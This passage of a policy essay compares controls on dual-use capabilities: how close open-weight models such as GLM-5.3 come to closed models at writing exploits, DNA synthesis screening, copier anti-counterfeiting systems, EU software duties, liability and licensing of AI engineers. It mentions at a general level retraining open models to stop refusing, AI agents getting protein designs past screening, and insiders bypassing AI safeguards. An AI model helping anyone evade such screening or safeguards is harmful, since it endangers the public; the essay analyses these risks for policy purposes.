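An organisation that American companies turn away can use an open-weight model like that, but it then relies on Chinese companies to keep releasing new ones. It can keep the models it has downloaded, because nobody can withdraw them from its own computers. This makes open-weight models dependable for defenders such as hospitals, but it also means that nobody can take them back from criminals. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according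 to newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

### An open model nearly catches up

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

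GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it tested the models on only a few networks. None had active defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would do against a well-protected company. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released in February 2026.

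AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. In July it looked as if they hadn't. American and British government testers gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 41 exploit-writing tasks, and it never achieved the most serious kind of success. With their safeguards off, the best closed models achieved it about 20 times on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

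Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month. The company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and it restricted access for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it. After that, anyone could download it. Z.ai acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people used or modified the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

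On one exploit benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. So less than five months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, anyone with suitable hardware could run a model nearly as good at this task. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse were weak.

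Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and would benefit from limits on open models. But other testers also thought GLM-5.3 was a big advance. On 17 September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

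GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the best closed model from April, but not with the best one from August. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits, it scored 54.4%, while the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model but was behind the leading models, AsiaOne reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Vetted users therefore still had better tools than everyone else. That advantage helps them find flaws first, but it doesn't protect systems that GLM-5.3 can already break into.

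### Whether attackers have used it

Lambert replied to Anthropic's warning on 6 October. He pointed out that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights more than a month earlier and nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models, according to Blanco.

Lambert (2026) was less sure by the end of the month. Researchers had just disclosed a run of critical flaws, including ones in PHP and the software-development platform GitLab, and people were calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also mentioned a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but noted that the industry had a long history of such hacks.

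None of this shows that GLM-5.3 caused serious harm. A disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and the PHP flaw appears to be the one defenders found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody seems to have publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 since Lambert's first reply. His narrow claim has held up so far, though he now takes the general danger more seriously.

Still, the lack of a public link between GLM-5.3 and any crime is weak evidence that criminals aren't using it. Anthropic can see when someone misuses a model on its servers, and has published accounts of such cases. No developer can watch an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a private computer, and investigators may find only the results of the attack. According to Axios, the security company Dream found in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

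Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy makes a weaker open model more dangerous than a stronger closed one. Criminals do much besides write sophisticated exploits, and a private agent could help with most of it. The argument seems right for ordinary crime, where attackers can usually choose an easy target, but it is less convincing for well-defended systems, which only the strongest models may be able to break into.

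### Controls that travel with the model

A developer that releases a model's weights can't vet users or cut them off, and people can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. To keep the model from learning a dangerous skill in the first place, the developer could instead leave the relevant material out of the training data.

Reserving expert-level AI for vetted users would be hard in security. Someone who understands how programs work already knows a lot about how they fail, and no developer would remove programming from a model it wants to sell to programmers. Z.ai's experience also suggests that attack skills can grow out of defensive training. The company trained GLM-5.3 to discover flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them also more than doubled, a larger gain than Z.ai had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

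Removing data may work better in biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with two AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, left out viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which works with genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Both models did badly on tasks involving the missing viruses. But when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it improved at predicting them. Leaving data out therefore offers little protection if users can easily find the data and train the model on it.

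Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling biological data at five levels, based on what a model could learn from it. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers general information about viruses that infect complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover how viruses move between species, spread among people and resist treatment. Level 4 covers variants that are more dangerous than the natural strains of viruses likely to cause pandemics. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak.

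This is also biology's closest counterpart to verified access. During the H5N1 dispute, nobody had a system for deciding which scientists could see the full papers. Bloomfield and colleagues propose letting approved researchers work with the most sensitive data inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer that holds the data. Researchers send it their programs and receive only results that have passed a safety check. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay there too. Health researchers in England, Wales and the United States already study patient records this way, though they rarely train large AI models on them.

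More than 100 researchers endorsed some form of data control at a conference marking Asilomar's 50th anniversary. Data control probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because useful measurements of a virus come from laboratories, which can decide what to release, while examples of flawed code are widely available. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs such measurements to become dangerous, but they point out that some models already use a virus's genetic sequence alone to predict how well it will thrive. If models can learn enough from the sequences already public, restricting new data will reduce the risk much less.

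### How much time this buys

In security, restricting access to a model has recently given about four to seven months before open models catch up. A developer can get a similar head start with each stronger model, as long as open models don't catch up faster. A piece in Lawfare argues that efforts to keep such models from criminals will fail, and that governments should concentrate on strengthening their computer systems instead. That prediction looks right in the long term, but the delay is still useful because strengthening those systems takes time.

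Five months is long enough for an organisation like Mozilla, which controls its own code, employs people to repair it and can send updates automatically, but it is too short for many others. Healey reports that installing patches takes an average of 243 days, so an organisation could still be exposed when an open model catches up, even if the patch existed on the first day. Volunteers who maintain open-source software need help fixing flaws more than they need a longer list of them.

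AISI tested only cybersecurity, so its estimate can't show how long a lead in biology would last. A lead of a few months would be less useful in biology anyway, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than patching software. Restrictions on biological capabilities would have to stay effective for years. That makes Bloomfield and colleagues' approach more promising than vetting users alone, but only for dangerous data that nobody has published yet.

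## Whether controls on materials and legal duties can replace restraint

A person who runs a capable AI model on a private computer may have no colleague, employer or AI company to answer to. But that person may still need to buy DNA or chemicals, and anyone who breaks into a computer is attacking a product that its maker could have made safer. Governments can control the sale of these materials and require makers to secure their products. These measures don't depend on skill being scarce, because they apply whether the person is a beginner or a professor.

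### What copiers did about banknotes

Forging money once took an engraver's skill. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) reports that in the early 1990s, 90% of counterfeit American banknotes still came from lithographic presses, usually run by professionals with special equipment. But the value of fake notes made on office copiers was rising, from about $1 million in 1990 to $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992.

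By 2001, 93% of the counterfeiting operations that American authorities shut down used digital equipment, up from less than 20% in 1995, according to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007). The report describes a new kind of forger, perhaps 18 years old, who learned from internet searches instead of from a master engraver. These forgers made a few notes at a time, spent them in shops, and left much less of a trail than a criminal gang with a printing press.

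In May 2000 the heads of the central banks of the G10, a group of eleven rich countries, authorised work on a technical defence against counterfeiting. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) developed the system, which the public learned about in 2004. A printer, scanner or image program with the system checks each image for features of major currencies and stops processing it if it recognises a protected banknote. The system doesn't track the user.

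Several leading manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily. The central banks gave software companies the detection code without explaining how it worked, presumably to keep that information from forgers. Some designers complained that the system would interfere with lawful pictures of money. Central banks offer approved images to people who need them. CBCDG now has 36 members.

Nobody seems to have measured how many forgeries the system prevented. The 2007 report by the National Research Council says the system "undoubtedly" deters casual forgers but won't stop a determined hacker. In fiscal year 2005, ink-jet printers and copier-type machines still produced 56% of the counterfeit money, by value, passed in the United States. Many people probably still owned machines without the system.

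Even so, fake notes stayed rare. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) cites an estimate of fewer than one in 10,000 American notes. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that authorities in the euro area found 14 fakes per million genuine notes in 2025. Redesigned notes, police work and machines that check cash must also have helped. The record is still impressive, because millions of households have had the equipment to attempt this crime for 25 years.

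Other fields can't easily copy the hidden mark that lets machines recognise banknotes. A central bank can add the mark because it designs the notes, but nobody can put a mark on every dangerous virus. A missed forgery also does little harm.

Another advantage of cash is that a note faces inspection every time it changes hands, while a dangerous piece of DNA only has to get past one supplier. The 2007 report illustrates the effect of repeated inspection with a model of how fake notes circulate. In the model, a security feature that deters 10% of attempts to make fake notes and 90% of attempts to spend them leaves only a third as much fake money in circulation as a feature with those percentages reversed.

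### How DNA screening works

Synthesis screening applies the copier's idea to biology: the supplier checks each order, and the customer who placed it, before making the DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to the Stony Brook team's synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that suppliers could use if they wished. A typical check has three steps:

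1. The supplier confirms who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to buy DNA, such as a job in a laboratory.
2. Software compares the order with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a person looks into it and may ask what the DNA is for. The supplier then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

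According to ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, the US health department's guidance also asks customers who pass on DNA containing such a sequence to check that the next recipient is legitimate and keep a record.

The third step takes the most work because almost all customers are honest. Suppose one order in a million is malicious, and the software flags 95% of malicious orders and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million orders, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones and at most one malicious one. Many of the false alarms would be orders from vaccine researchers and others with good reason to work on dangerous viruses. A supplier that can't afford careful follow-up will be tempted to approve every flagged order.

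### How reliable the checks are

In 2023 an MIT team that included Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments couldn't infect anyone. The United States had no binding screening rule at the time, so the test mainly shows how poorly voluntary screening worked.

Chan and colleagues explain that screening software has relied heavily on similarity to known hazards, but AI can design working proteins that don't resemble known ones. ESM3, for example, designed a glowing protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Someone might redesign a toxin in the same way.

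In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and several partner organisations used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and tested whether four screening programs could detect them. The programs flagged the natural proteins but missed many of the variants. After developers updated the software, it caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is uncertain how many of the remaining 3% would have been dangerous.

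The Microsoft team borrowed coordinated disclosure from security research to give the software's developers time to make those updates. This worked because only a few developers had to act. The approach may be harder to keep up, since Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent in *ABC-Bench* beat the median expert at a task that involved getting designs past screening.

Google DeepMind has tried watermarking AI-designed proteins. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept for a watermark that doesn't stop the protein from working. An attacker would use a design tool that adds no watermark, but the mark could still help suppliers approve honest orders faster, leaving reviewers more time for other orders.

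In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep would-be attackers from finding out which suppliers are weak.

Even with targets that high, an attacker can try more than one supplier. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a particular order, 72% of all suppliers would stop it. Someone who tried three at random would have a 63% chance of finding one that let the order through, but also a 98% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Screening would therefore protect people much better if suppliers reported their alarms to an authority that could act on them quickly, instead of just turning the customer away.

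### Who has to screen

In the United States, a 2024 framework first made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the White House issued its successor on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

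Under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must run every order of 50 or more genetic letters through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both the screening services and the suppliers by trying to fool them. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

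A researcher who buys from anyone else can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties give universities a strong incentive to comply. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, if NIST has the money to carry out its role.

The policy doesn't cover people who spend their own money, such as the man convicted over the Reedley laboratory. Suppliers that sell to both covered and private buyers may screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers saves money by not screening. NTI notes that the policy itself acknowledges this makes competition unfair.

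*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, describes other gaps. Esvelt welcomes the policy but worries that someone could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall points out that people can alter a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money in time.

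Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, remove the need for a supplier. The policy treats new machines much as central banks treated printers, by requiring built-in controls. The machines must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify. Gronvall is concerned about the many machines already in laboratories, which don't have these controls. The government encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Old synthesisers will eventually wear out, as old printers do, but until then a synthesiser could do far more harm than a printer.

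Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would have the Commerce Department write rules for the industry. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists the bill's main provisions as audits, a way for suppliers to detect divided orders without revealing their customers' secrets, and civil penalties of up to $750,000. The House has a similar bill. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support makes sense, since a law would force their cheaper rivals to screen too.

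The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but they have no legal force until the European Parliament and national governments adopt them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This is plausible for large exporters but less so for a small company that sells only in its own country.

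The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* goes further and proposes that the US government license sensitive laboratory equipment. Buyers would need advance approval, and the government would track each machine if it changed hands. Licensing would make sense if screening pushes attackers towards making their own DNA, but it would also burden the community laboratories that have done most to teach amateurs good habits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* warns that governments already lack the capacity to enforce the controls they have.

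### Duties on software makers

Writing an exploit requires no purchased raw material that a government could control. The closest equivalent is the flaw that the exploit uses, so governments have started to put legal duties on the companies that make flawed products.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest such law. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must not release a product with a known flaw that attackers could exploit. They must also have a policy for coordinated disclosure and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

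| Date under the Act | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting: a warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design and updates |

The Act turns half of the disclosure norm into law. A manufacturer has to accept reports of flaws and fix them, but a person who finds a flaw is as free as before to publish it, sell it or keep it secret. Regulating the manufacturers seems the right choice, because the EU has no way to track down everyone with an AI model, whereas it can fine a company.

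However, reporting could backfire. In 2023, security experts warned in an open letter that a government collection of unfixed flaws would attract spies and criminals. The final law lets authorities delay sharing a report in some cases, but the collection will still exist.

It is too early to know whether the Act improves security, because its main duties don't take effect for another year. In Faghani's terms, it should reduce the number of new flaws and make companies pay for more people to fix old ones. It does less for volunteers. The Act mostly exempts free software that people develop outside a business, as it should, because a fine won't give an unpaid maintainer more time. But a company that finds a flaw in a free component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could ease the shortage of repairs, because so many commercial products contain the same free components.

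### Liability and automatic repair

Schneier's observation that flaws cost users more than vendors is also an argument for liability. Suppose a company could spend $1 million a year on security to cut the yearly chance of a $50 million breach from 10% to 5%. The spending would prevent an average of $2.5 million in losses a year, so it is worthwhile overall. But if customers bear 90% of the losses, the company saves only $250,000, so it has no financial reason to spend the money. If liability rules made the company cover half of the losses, it would save $1.25 million, which is more than the security costs.

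Software companies have usually avoided this by disclaiming responsibility in their licence terms. New EU liability rules, which cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can hold a manufacturer responsible for failing to provide security updates. Only individuals can claim compensation, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. A patient harmed when criminals shut down a hospital's computers might have a case against the software's maker, but the hospital couldn't use these rules to recover its own losses. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that a White House AI task force had made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks.

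Liability works well for harm that is common and that a company can afford to pay for. It works poorly for pandemics, because the damage would far exceed the assets of any DNA supplier, and proving where the virus came from could take years. A supplier that would go bankrupt after a $100 million claim has no extra financial reason to fear a $1 trillion one. Mandatory insurance would help a little, because an insurer could require screening before anything went wrong.

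A law can require a patch, but someone still has to write it, and AI might be able to. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and correctly patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Since then, OpenAI's agents have drafted patches for all 948 serious flaws they found in Linux.

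Automatic repair is the only substitute here that improves as AI does. Someone still has to trust the patch, and a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A human team had released it, and hospitals and airlines had good reason to install such updates without delay. If owners of critical systems test every patch for weeks, they lose much of the benefit of fast repair. And many of the old medical devices and home routers that Healey worries about can't install updates at all.

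### Licensing people

Governments could also control who may do the work. In the *Washington University Law Review*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a profession like medicine. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and would have to complete standard training and show that they were competent to get one. They would also have to follow technical and ethical rules written by the profession, and a tribunal of their peers could end the career of anyone who broke them.

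Sharma argues that regulation and lawsuits don't reach the decisions that make AI harmful. Governments lack the expertise to regulate engineering in detail and may end up serving the industry. People who sue AI companies struggle to show a harm that courts recognise, and an American law called Section 230 protects online services from many claims. A licensed engineer, however, could refuse an order to rush out an unsafe product on the grounds that obeying would be malpractice. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced to help doctors with COVID-19. Some took less than four weeks to build, and reviewers found that none was ready for use on patients.

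Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard yet, because the field is young and its members disagree about what good practice is. Sharma replies that this is the reason to create a profession, which would force engineers to settle on standards. She may be right in the long run, but until engineers agree, a tribunal would have little except its own members' opinions to judge them by.

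An earlier attempt to license software engineers gives some support to Choi. American licensing boards introduced an examination for them in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Hardly anyone wanted a licence because most could get a job without one. Sharma's compulsory licence would solve that problem, but only by giving the profession the power to keep competitors out. She acknowledges this danger and offers ways to limit it.

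A licence binds people only if they can't get what they need without one. An unlicensed surgeon can't get an operating theatre, and in the EU a member of the public can't lawfully buy some explosives precursors without a licence. In both cases, somebody controls access and checks for a licence. Nobody does this when a person uses an open-weight model to attack a target on the internet, so a hacking licence would restrain only those who already obey the law. It might even leave defenders worse off by excluding self-taught researchers.

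Sharma's proposal avoids much of this problem because it would license the people who build AI rather than those who use it. Training a leading model takes a large company's computers, so an engineer can't easily do it alone. The engineers who train these models are also a fairly small group with careers to lose, much like the virologists of the 1970s. A duty to test for dangerous abilities before release, with a personal penalty for ignoring it, could therefore have some effect. But an American tribunal couldn't discipline the Chinese engineers who built GLM-5.3, and no tribunal can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

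A tribunal also has to hear about the offence. Several scientists knew what He Jiankui was planning and didn't report it, and the chemical industry's trade association never expelled a member from Responsible Care. Sharma would let the public, as well as colleagues, bring complaints. That should help once a product has hurt someone, but not much when only a few people inside a company know about a decision.

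### Comparing the substitutes

The table includes three measures from earlier in the story: precursor controls, verified access to AI models and shorter disclosure deadlines.

| Substitute | What it controls | Best suited to | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote-style detection | What a machine will copy or make | Currency; new DNA synthesisers | Fakes stayed rare, but nobody isolated the effect | Old machines; determined hackers |
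| Precursor controls | Sales of ingredients | Chemistry | Fewer small drug laboratories; little lasting effect on supply | Substitutes and imports |
| DNA synthesis screening | Sales of DNA and synthesisers | Biology | Poor results in 2023; 97% of likely-to-work AI designs caught after updates | Suppliers that don't screen; divided orders |
| Verified access | Use of the strongest AI models | Security, for a few months | Large firms fixed many flaws early | Open-weight models catch up |
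| Shorter disclosure deadlines | How long a flaw stays secret | Security | None yet at 30 or 60 days | Too few people to write fixes |
| Duties on software makers | How products are built and updated | Security | Main EU duties not yet in force | Volunteers and abandoned products |
| Liability | Who pays for harm | Security | Little for software so far | Damage larger than the company |
| Automatic repair | How long a flaw stays open | Security | 43 of 54 flaws patched in a contest | Bad patches; devices that can't update |
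| Licensing AI engineers | Who may build commercial AI | AI development | Voluntary licence for software engineers attracted 81 candidates | Foreign developers; silent colleagues |

Computer security has the most substitutes for restraint, and most of them limit the damage an attack does, so they help even when one gets through. Biology has far fewer, and the most developed, screening DNA orders, has to stop an attack in advance. Governments should therefore hold DNA suppliers to a much higher standard than software companies, but the EU has a binding law for software and only a proposal for DNA. Gronvall also argues for spending more on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

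Chemistry is an intermediate case. Suppliers can refuse to sell an ingredient, as they can with DNA, but many dangerous chemicals have so many ordinary uses that a refusal is hard to justify. Because a chemical attack can't spread from person to person, a control that sometimes fails is still worth having.

These measures do little to stop a trusted insider. Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right about him, did not need to order DNA because he already worked with anthrax. Chan and colleagues make the same point about AI safeguards, which insiders can get around because they already have authorisation. An insider's immediate colleagues have the best chance of stopping them, and whether those colleagues speak up still depends on what their profession expects.
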